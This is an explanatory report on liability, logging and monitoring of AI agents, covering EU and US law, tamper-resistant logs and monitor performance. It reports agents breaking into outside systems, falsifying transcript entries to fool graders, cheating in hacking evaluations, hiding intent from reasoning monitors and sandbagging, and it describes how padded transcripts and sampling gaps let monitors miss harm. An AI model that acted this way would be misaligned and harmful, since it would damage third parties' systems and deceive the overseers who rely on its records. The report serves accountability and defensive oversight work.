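Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so the victim need not prove what anyone should have known. The classic common-law example is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Some of the Singapore group thought an agent escaping its instructions was similar, while others objected to treating agents as inherently dangerous.

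Supporters of strict liability point out that victims rarely have access to the logs, the model or the engineers. They also argue that under a negligence rule, if Alice, Company Y and the developer of Company Y's model all took reasonable care, Z would bear its own loss even though it gained nothing from the agent. Critics answer that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike, may deter open-source developers and exposes companies to losses of almost any size.

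In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it is flexible and takes more account of the benefits that AI brings to others. He would strengthen it with a "malfunction doctrine", under which a jury could hear a case if a model behaved much as a human criminal would, even without further evidence of what the developer had done wrong. He would also let victims recover for some purely economic losses, which negligence law often excludes. Both changes would help the owner of a computer that an agent had entered.

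Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He concludes that courts cannot solve this and that governments or neutral experts must check developers' work in advance. His warning applies to negligence as well as to strict liability. A strictly liable company has less to gain from not knowing about a danger, since it must pay either way, but it may still want to hide evidence that its agent caused the harm.

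Strict liability is most defensible for a hacking evaluation that has its safeguards removed and a route to the internet, because the danger is obvious and outsiders bear the risk without benefiting directly. It would be excessive for a calendar assistant. IMDA's group considered compromises such as limiting strict liability to certain high-risk uses or capping the damages.

The EU already has strict liability for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Htin explains that a court can presume a defect caused the harm if the technology makes causation too hard to prove. However, the directive compensates only individuals, so a government whose portal an agent had entered could not claim under it. Ramakrishnan also lists internal deployment among the gaps in American product liability, which matters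 because several of the agents in the 2026 incidents were being tested internally.

### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed duties to monitor AI in operation, but they cover only "high-risk" systems and do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in areas such as employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

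Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" that develops a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically and to let people oversee and stop it. A deployer must use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that this duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. IAPP adds that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. A deployer should be able to name the reviewer and show what triggers an intervention.

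A reviewer who only watches a screen is not enough. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit, although it had already malfunctioned and a safe exit was clearly marked. People who watch a mostly reliable system also lose concentration. A deployer that expects one employee to approve hundreds of routine actions an hour has made that employee responsible without providing much oversight.

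Because they apply only to high-risk systems, these requirements leave out many agents. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but a general coding agent or a gym-booking assistant usually would not. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they do not specify how closely an ordinary deployer should watch an agent.

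California has no comparable monitoring rule, but *California AB 316* (2025), cited here from AGORA's unofficial copy, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other parties. A deployer's earlier incidents and unread alerts are therefore especially important evidence, because they may show that it could have foreseen what the agent did.

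Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act in May 2026. The new law drops the requirements for impact assessments and a risk management framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

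The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, health care and similar matters. Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring and human review, and both must keep records for at least three years. Developers must also report any update they know "or reasonably should know" is likely to materially affect the system's performance. In discrimination cases, courts divide liability according to relative fault, and a contract cannot shift one party's share to the other. The law would not normally cover an agent that broke into a computer, but its division of tasks between developer and deployer is a useful model.

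Singapore has not legislated on liability for agents. Most of IMDA's group thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, though claimants would struggle to prove their claims. The group made no specific policy recommendations, and its paper is only a basis for discussion.

| Law or document | Position in early December 2026 | What it contributes on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
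| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Human oversight, monitoring and at least six months of logs |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | No monitoring duty, but records help a producer defend itself |
| California AB 316 | In force | No monitoring duty; bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously |
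| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Monitoring instructions and three years of records, for decisions about consumers |
| Singapore's paper on agents | Not binding | Matches reasonable measures to each party's control |

### Dividing the work by control

Statutes leave much of the division of duties between developer and deployer to courts and contracts. IMDA asks what each party controls and what it could reasonably have done within that area. For monitoring, what each party can see also matters.

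A bank that runs a coding agent on a model it reaches over the internet can see each tool call, meaning each request by the agent to run a command or open a file. The bank also knows which systems matter and whether anyone has approved the work, but it may not see the model's full chain of thought. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning from users and offered a summary in ChatGPT. The model's developer can read the reasoning as it passes through its servers but cannot see most of the bank's network.

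The developer and the bank will therefore each miss things the other could catch. If the agent deletes a database, only the bank can readily tell whether the deletion was planned maintenance or a disaster. If the agent's chain of thought contains a plan to use a colleague's password because approval would take too long, the bank may see only an ordinary login. The developer is also the only party that can notice the same behavior across fifty customers.

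A developer that withholds the reasoning should therefore share the work of monitoring it. It could run its own monitor and alert the customer, or give the customer a risk score without revealing the text. The developer may have good commercial and safety reasons to keep the reasoning private, but it should not then expect the customer to catch problems that are visible only in the reasoning.

A developer's monitoring has limits. Some customers insist that the developer store none of their data, which rules out later review but not an automatic check during the run. The developer may also mistake authorised work for an attack because it lacks context, since a security firm testing its own server looks much like a criminal attacking someone else's. IMDA stresses that a chain of thought is not always a faithful account of why a model acted, so the developer's view does not replace the bank's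 record of actions.

| Party | What it can usually see and stop | What it can reasonably be asked to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts the model for customers | Prompts, reasoning and requested tool calls; can suspend an account or withdraw a model | Signs of planned evasion or attack, and patterns across customers; should tell customers about known failures |
| Deployer | Tool calls, credentials and its own systems; can revoke access and end the run | Each consequential action, whether it was authorised, and any contact with outside systems |
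| Individual user | The request and the result, and sometimes the steps; can stop the task | Requests for approval and obvious errors, but not every step |
| Developer running its own agents | The reasoning, the tool calls and the test network; can stop everything | All that a developer and a deployer would watch |
| Government | What companies report and what its inspectors find; can order changes or stop a test | Whether companies running dangerous agents actually monitor them |

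The division of duties depends on how the deployer obtains the model. If it downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can run, it can record the model's full reasoning itself, while the developer sees nothing. The deployer should then do most of the monitoring, and the developer's main duty is to describe the model's known weaknesses at release. With a ready-made assistant like Alice's, there is also a seller between the developer and the user. The seller chose the tools and can test the whole product, so it is better placed than Alice to prevent a hack. Alice had already told the agent to ask first, and users would have little reason to use an assistant if they had to watch every click.

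Parties also need to share what they know. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires this when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out such a use. For other agents, a contract can require similar sharing by naming whom the developer should alert and how quickly the deployer must respond.

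A contract cannot remove a duty to someone who is not a party to it. Company Y's terms of use made Alice responsible for everything the agent did, and they might help Y in a dispute with her, but Z never agreed to them. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring may not work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Where that is true, a deployer has to limit the agent's access or slow it down until someone can follow what it does, because adding a person or a monitor that is bound to fall behind does not meet its duty.

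## Keeping logs that can prove what an agent did

If an agent harms someone, both the deployer and the injured party will need records to show whether the deployer monitored the agent properly, but usually only the deployer has them. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct what happened, check it against the rules and assign responsibility. They think most deployed systems don't leave enough.

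### What investigators need to find out

After an agent harms someone, investigators need to know which agent acted, on whose instruction, with which credentials, through which tools and on which outside systems. A court deciding what the deployer knew also needs to know who saw the alerts.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They sort the causes of an incident into system factors (such as a fault in the code around the model), contextual factors (such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions) and cognitive errors (such as misreading the user's request). To tell these causes apart, investigators need three categories of information:

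- **Activity logs** contain everything that goes into and comes out of the model and the software around it, including the model's reasoning.
- **System documentation and access** cover the exact version, its settings and its recent changes. In serious cases investigators may need the model itself, so that they can rerun the incident.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned, and how the agent got access to it. A user or developer may have supplied a password, or the agent may have opened its own account.

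Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The activity log and the model's reasoning would help show which happened.

Their list includes the output of automated filters, but not a record of who read it. A deployer should therefore also record when each alert fired, who opened it, what they saw and what they decided. OpenAI discloses in its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion that a security tool flagged suspicious network scanning on 27 June and that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Nobody can judge that advice fairly without knowing what information the staff had.

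| Question | What to record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Run number, model version and settings | Investigators cannot separate this run from others or repeat it |
| On whose instruction? | The user's request, and the parent task if another agent passed it on | The last agent in the chain seems to have acted alone |
| With which credentials? | An identifier for each login or token, and who issued it (never the password itself) | Many runs look alike |
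| Through which tools? | Each tool call with its time, full content and result | The log shows a database query but not what the agent asked for |
| On which outside systems? | Address, time and amount of data, recorded at the network boundary | The victim has nothing to match with its own records |
| Who saw the alerts? | Time of each alert, who opened it and what they decided | Nobody can date the deployer's knowledge |

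A log with thousands of entries can still omit the one an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email that discloses too much. The log records both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person approved the second attempt, so an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or got round them. If a log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to check whether an agent followed a rule that requires approval.

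Logging is more complicated when agents delegate work to other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a sample log format in which each entry has one number identifying the whole job and another identifying the task that requested the action, so an investigator can follow the chain back to its start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the work of keeping these records consistent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. Developers build the logging system, which deployers configure and protect.

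### Tracing one request to one run

Suppose a clinic in Denmark discovers that somebody downloaded a file of patient records from its server at 02:14 on 3 March. The clinic's log gives the file name and an internet address, which belongs to a Canadian company that runs agents. The company's records allow the following trace:

1. The network gateway, through which all the company's outgoing traffic passes, sent one request to the clinic at 02:14. The request came from a run using credential 4471.
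2. The credential register shows that the company issued 4471 to a single run at 01:50.
3. That run's transcript contains a tool call at 02:14 with the same file name, as well as the model version and the reasoning before the call.
4. The run's parent task began with an employee's instruction at 01:48 to compile clinics' opening hours.
5. A monitor flagged the download at 02:15, and a member of staff opened the alert at 08:10.

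The clinic can now show that the agent went well beyond its instructions and that the company had actual knowledge from 08:10. It can also argue that a reasonable company would have read the alert sooner.

Now suppose 400 runs share one login. The gateway log shows thirty requests to the clinic that night, all under the same name. The clinic can still prove that the file went to the company, because the internet address is the same. But the company can trace the request only to the shared login. Three transcripts mention the file, and if they don't give a time for each action, nobody can tell which run downloaded it. The clinic then cannot establish whose instruction led to the download or whether the 02:15 alert was about the right run.

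Shared logins are a problem. OpenAI gave many of its research runs the same credential for an internal store of software packages, and agents used it to leave messages for one another. The company removed the credential from new runs in early July, after agents had taken over the store.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, later matched messages in the rebuilt store to runs by searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct the time of each action. They checked their method against twenty exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The method worked reasonably well, but if each run had had its own credential, they could have done much of the work by looking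 up a number. Software can issue such credentials automatically and let them expire when the run ends.

### What to keep, where and for how long

Summaries are easier to read than transcripts, but they are poor evidence. METR used AI agents to analyse transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens (word fragments). One of them summarised a run in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A summary can help a reader find the right passage in a transcript, but only if the deployer has kept it. A deployer should therefore keep the full transcript for an agent that can reach outside systems, though a list of changes and invitations is normally enough for a calendar assistant.

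Storage space is seldom a good excuse for not keeping logs. A million tokens of English text take up roughly four megabytes, so 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would take up about 26 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Screenshots and copied files need more room.

The deployer must keep the log in a place the agent cannot write to. Nian and colleagues grade logs by how well they resist tampering. The lowest grade is for logs that anyone with access can change unnoticed. The second is for logs to which the system can only add entries. The third is for hash chains, in which each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. The highest grade is for logs with digital signatures, which let an outsider check the entries without trusting the deployer's system.

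*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a design that lets an action run only after the system has saved a record of it, so an agent cannot act before the action is logged. The delay need not be long. Nian and colleagues report that a system that checked each tool call and signed the record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

These protections work only if the agent can't get the signing key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes signed logs for agents that work across organisations, concedes that the signatures prove nothing if somebody steals the key. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) therefore recommends treating the systems that record and display agents' activity as critical security infrastructure and protecting them accordingly.

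Retention periods should reflect how long people take to discover harm. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. They recommend a similar default period for complete logs, and longer retention when an investigation begins or the agent's work is risky.

Keeping logs for only thirty days would be too short for many intrusions. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's entry into the Australian portal, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have had no record of it. Six months, the minimum in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, is a more sensible starting point for full transcripts of agents with internet access. A deployer could keep a condensed record of actions, credentials and alerts for several years, because lawsuits often come long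 after the events. Once it learns of a possible incident, it should stop deleting anything relevant.

### When a log is false or incomplete

The best evidence on whether agents falsify their own records comes from the Hugging Face intrusion. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96 (about 7%) contained falsified passages, which showed a different command or result from the real one. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some cases. All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot. It also looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. In the cases found, the agents falsified the passages to fool an automated grader that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts.

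OpenAI also reports that its models have tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs. It says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

| Record | What METR reports | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Log files on the agents' own machines | Agents often edited them, without affecting the transcripts | Models sometimes tried to erase or alter message logs |
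| Transcripts that OpenAI gave METR | At least 96 contain falsified tool calls; no sign that agents changed earlier entries | No separate statement |
| Logs that graders and monitors finally see | No separate finding | No observed attempt affected them |

The two accounts are consistent about the files on the agents' own machines, which were separate from the transcripts. They are harder to reconcile about the falsified tool calls. OpenAI does not specify whether its graders and monitors see the same transcripts it gave METR. If they do, OpenAI's statement seems to conflict with the 96 cases, unless OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system wrote it. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so its findings are not a reply to that statement.

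METR also understood that OpenAI's grader for this test did not read transcripts. That could explain why the falsified passages did not affect grading, but not what the monitors saw. The 7% figure is therefore consistent with OpenAI's statement and does not prove that any monitor was deceived.

The remedy for this problem is a second record, made by a system the agent does not control. If the transcript in the Danish example showed a harmless search at 02:14, the gateway's record of a download from the clinic would contradict it. Signatures and hash chains would not have solved the problem, because they can prove that nobody changed an entry after it was written but not that the entry was true.

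Gaps are more common than falsifications. METR believes it had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the week it studied. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, often because the agent's machine had reset, and an unknown share seemed to end early. Agents also exchanged some messages outside that board. A court should therefore be cautious when a company relies on something's absence from the transcript to argue that it did not happen. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, so an auditor can tell whether a missing step never happened or the system failed to record it.

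*AI Identity* (2026) explains that an audit trail records an agent's actions but cannot prove that its intent was legitimate. This is true even of a complete and accurate log. The agent's chain of thought may help show its intent, but it does not always reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

### Privacy and access for injured parties

Keeping a full log creates risks of its own. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the log may contain the entire task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it attractive to thieves. If an agent has stolen patient records, its transcript may contain a second copy of them. A deployer that kept the transcript as evidence would also be keeping the stolen records, and each copy shared with an investigator would add to the harm.

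*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* proposes logging only a fingerprint of each tool call's content, which can reduce the risk. If the clinic produces the exact request it received, an auditor can check whether it matches the fingerprint. But if nobody has the original, the auditor cannot use the fingerprint to recover what the agent sent. A better compromise is to keep fingerprints in the long-term log and the full content in a separate encrypted store. The deployer would delete the full content sooner and open the store only for an investigation. Staff who review routine alerts would not need access to it.

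The injured party should normally receive every log entry about its own systems, including what the agent read or changed and which credentials it used. It seldom needs data belonging to the deployer's other customers or the model's full reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted logs in incident reports and fuller records for investigators who ask for them. In a lawsuit, an independent expert could examine the full records under a court's confidentiality order.

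METR's investigation is a partial model for this. Its team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read unredacted transcripts, while OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed to limit it to seven questions. OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and provided a much broader set after the investigators pointed out gaps. A court's expert should be able to choose the search terms, because whoever selects the records can influence the findings.

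The analysis also used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which OpenAI donated. A small clinic could not afford that. Recording an agent's actions costs little compared with reading the records later, so a court may need to make the deployer pay for at least part of the search.

Victims should keep their own logs too. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, it contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its records. These matches suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Comparing logs in this way remains slow because, according to *AI Identity*, no common log format has been widely adopted.

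### What a court may infer from missing records

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for American tort law, which governs claims for wrongful harm. The standard would apply to the companies that design agents. An agent should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain its advice is, and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The fourth requirement is forensic logging. Whoever controls the recording system must preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and the state of the system.

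Courts would use the log to find the step at which the agent left its authorised task. Yao discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log would show whether the agent chose the sponsorship to get him to Davos, whether his permissions covered the sponsorship, and whether the software had asked him to confirm.

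The likely defendant usually controls the logs, and Yao argues that it should not benefit from gaps in them. Yao would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design. A court could also assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it (an adverse inference), or require that party to prove its innocence.

The proposal would go further than current American practice. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Those rules also don't help against a company that never made any records. Yao acknowledges that the proposal is untested against court decisions. It could also be unfair to a deployer that deleted records to comply with privacy law.

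A more defensible approach is to ask what records a reasonable deployer would have kept for that agent. If a company ran a hacking test with internet access and recorded nothing, the missing logs are evidence of carelessness. The same probably isn't true of a calendar provider that deleted old transcripts on a published schedule before anyone complained, though deleting them after a complaint would be far more suspicious.

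A court should also infer no more from missing logs than it needs to fill the gap they leave. Suppose the Danish clinic proves that the download came from the Canadian company's network, and the company has no transcripts. A court could reasonably accept that one of the company's agents took the file without permission, and that an ordinary monitor would have raised an alarm. It should not infer that an employee ordered the theft. If nothing connects the download request to the company, the company's lack of logs proves nothing about the download.

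Reconstructing what an agent did after the event is a poor substitute for keeping logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that embeds hidden identifying signals in the text that agents write. When they removed all the agents' names from the text, the method identified the right agent less than a quarter of the time. That was better than the alternatives they tested, but far too unreliable to prove a case.

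In a claim between states, the missing records would more often be about supervision. The International Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Diallo* (2010), a case about the Democratic Republic of the Congo's treatment of a Guinean businessman. It reasoned that a public authority can generally produce documents showing that it followed the required procedures, while a claimant can hardly prove that it did not. The Court added that failing to produce them does not always establish a breach. By analogy, if Canada claimed to have inspected the company's monitoring, a tribunal could expect to see the inspection report.

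## Choosing monitors and measuring what they miss

A log can prevent harm only if a person or program reads it in time. Nobody can read millions of runs, so most deployers need software to pick out the few that deserve attention. How well that software works helps determine what a deployer should have known.

Three figures describe a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of harmful runs that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Delay is the time between the harmful action and the alert. Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a monitor that flagged every run would have perfect recall and be useless.

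### Network rules and security alerts

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule that detects only a specified event, such as contact with a certain destination, use of a certain command or transfer of a certain amount of data. Any deployer that controls the agent's network or tools can run such a rule cheaply and use it to block the event as well as report it. The rule will catch nearly every instance of the event, provided the traffic passes the point where the rule applies.

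The number of false alarms depends on how unusual the event is where the monitor runs. Any outside connection is suspicious inside a sealed test, but elsewhere agents handle web addresses all day for innocent reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, made after Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking evaluations. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as serious. The first stage produced about 2.3 million flags for each incident. That rate is acceptable in a deliberately wide search of old records, but no team could respond to a live alarm that went off so often.

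Conventional security tools check for general signs of intrusion, such as malware, odd logins or a program scanning a network for open connections. Most organisations with a security team already have them. These tools monitor machines and network traffic but not the agent's instructions, so they cannot easily distinguish an attack from a test that an engineer requested.

A security alert at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught an agent trying to get into the institute's own test infrastructure. Staff had accidentally misconfigured a hacking task so that it was impossible to solve, and the agent wrote and ran code on an external service to attempt the break-in. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no damage, but notes that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. AISI's systems raised the alert because they were the target.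 If the agent had attacked someone else's systems from the same external service, the victim's security tools might have been the only ones to detect it.

### A second model that reads the agent's work

To judge whether an agent's actions fit its task, a second AI model needs the agent's instructions, tool calls and results, and a description of what to look for. Any deployer that can see its agent's tool calls can run such a monitor, but must pay for the second model.

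Some of these monitors check each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built after the intrusions. The monitor looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Before then, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

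Blocking removes most of the delay, but each false positive then interrupts legitimate work. A deployer may therefore reserve blocking for actions that are hard to undo and use a slower review for the rest.

The most detailed measurements concern that slower kind of review. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers the monitoring of agents that the company's staff use, mainly for coding. One monitor reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. A second reads the same text and also the prompt, which contains the earlier steps of the run. Anthropic tested two versions of the second monitor. The original gave its verdict immediately, while its replacement reasons before deciding.

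**Share of each test set that Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor flagged**

| Test | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 69 runs in which the agent succeeded at a harmful side task | 70% | 93% |
| SHADE-Arena, a test of secret side tasks, with extended reasoning by the agent | 94% | 97% |
| The same test without extended reasoning | 89% | 94% |
| Seven real internal transcripts showing recklessness or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
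| 20 hard cases, each tested three times | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The version that reasons caught more on most of the artificial tests, but it flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic. Some of that flagged traffic may have been harmful, so the last row is not quite a false positive rate. But if harm is rare, most of those flags must be false alarms.

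The seven real transcripts are the closest to what a deployer would face, but they are too few to give a reliable percentage. The larger tests used invented or staged misbehaviour, which may be easier or harder to spot than real misbehaviour. Another company should not assume it would get the same recall on its own agents.

The results for long transcripts are a more useful guide to design. A monitor that caught nearly nine in ten hard cases missed most of them when harmless text surrounded the harmful part. Anthropic notes that this test is less like its own practice, which is to run the monitor many times during a transcript. A deployer whose agents work for hours should do the same. A monitor that reads a run only once, at the end, is more likely to miss harm and can report it only after it has happened.

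Review after the fact can still be fast. In a case Rein cites, an OpenAI agent reached an external chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours, so the delay was in stopping the agent. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, reviewed on the order of 50 runs a week, which software had selected as the most worrying. That pace suits research into how a model misbehaves, but an outsider whose server an agent has entered may need a warning the same day.

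### How much the reasoning reveals

A monitor that reads the chain of thought may detect a plan before the agent acts on it, and may also distinguish a mistake from a deliberate violation. The organisation that hosts the model can run such a monitor, but customers who receive only a summary of the reasoning usually cannot.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows that one model can detect misbehaviour, including attempts to subvert tests in coding tasks, by reading another model's reasoning. The monitor can be the weaker model, as when GPT-4o monitored a model of the o3-mini class. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) again describes this method as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

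Anthropic's tests of the monitor that reads only the agent's writing seem to support this. Using only the reasoning, it flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena runs that researchers had selected for stealth, and 97% when they removed direct discussion of the secret goal, so it did not depend on an open admission. It flagged only 72% of single passages of invented reasoning. Anthropic explains that the monitor sometimes missed cases where the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Although a rejected plan does no harm, several of them would give a deployer reason to expect that a later run might go further.

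AISI's study is less encouraging because it looked at misbehaviour that nobody had staged. The agents had to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, by hacking into a simulated environment. Each task had rules about which systems and methods were allowed, and AISI counted any action outside them as cheating. The agents were not prompted to cheat. An automated monitor read the complete runs, and researchers revised it several times to reduce false positives. To estimate how much it missed, they compared its results with cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting rates of cheating as lower bounds.

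All five models cheated, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some agents searched the internet for the solution, while others attacked systems outside the task, including the one they were running on.

The models' reasoning often did not reveal the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning at all in 87% of cases, because it sets how much to write for each action. A monitor that relied on the reasoning behind the cheating action could therefore have caught at most 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases and 13% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

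These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 96%. Anthropic measured how often a monitor recognises misbehaviour when it has reasoning to read, whereas AISI's figures show how often there was nothing relevant to read. A deployer needs both numbers, as well as a monitor that reads actions. AISI's own monitor read actions and identified the cases in which the reasoning did not mention the misbehaviour.

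Asking the agent afterwards is no substitute for monitoring. The models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, however, the chain of thought shows that the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Developers can make a model's reasoning less readable without intending to. OpenAI found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" during training did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intent. Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of training for a similar reason, but it discovered in 2026 that misconfigurations had let a fraction of runs train on it. A deployer cannot detect such training from outside, so the developer should disclose it, and the deployer should test its monitor again whenever the model changes.

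### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it calculates large sets of numbers that represent what it has read and what it may write next. Researchers can train a small program to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany, for example, deception, or use another tool to translate the numbers into words. Such a monitor has the advantage of not depending on what the model writes, but it needs access to the model's internals, so only the developer or a deployer running an open-weight model can use it.

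AISI tried this approach on sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. One team trained models to imitate weaker ones, and another tried to identify the imitators. Reading transcripts and prompting the models to confess had very little success. AISI called methods that used internal activity "significantly more promising". The experiment concerned hidden ability, so it does not show how many break-ins such a monitor would catch.

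Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A court could therefore hardly call a deployer careless for lacking such a monitor, though a developer that runs one still has to respond to its alerts.

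### Runs that no monitor reads

A monitor's test results apply only to the runs it receives. In April 2026, Anthropic's monitors covered most of its staff's use of agents, but at different rates. The monitor that reads prompts sampled 25% of exchanges containing actions from the most common agent software. Because each prompt repeats earlier steps, this sample covered most of a typical long run. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the monitor sampled only 0.2%. At that rate, it would have about an 18% chance of receiving at least one step of a 100-step run.

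More important, the break-ins happened in evaluations, and Anthropic disclosed that this system did not cover most evaluations. Anthropic did keep logs of them, which allowed a later search.

OpenAI's figures also show how hard it is for a company to know how much of its traffic it monitors. According to IT Brief Australia, the company said in March 2026 that its internal coding monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from unusual or local setups. The monitor could see the entire conversation, including reasoning and tool results.

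Outside researchers later produced lower estimates. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, with access to the company's code and staff, that examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the estimates. About 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that the company's stronger models generated through its main internal interface was eligible for monitoring. For its internal coding agents, the share was 99.2%.

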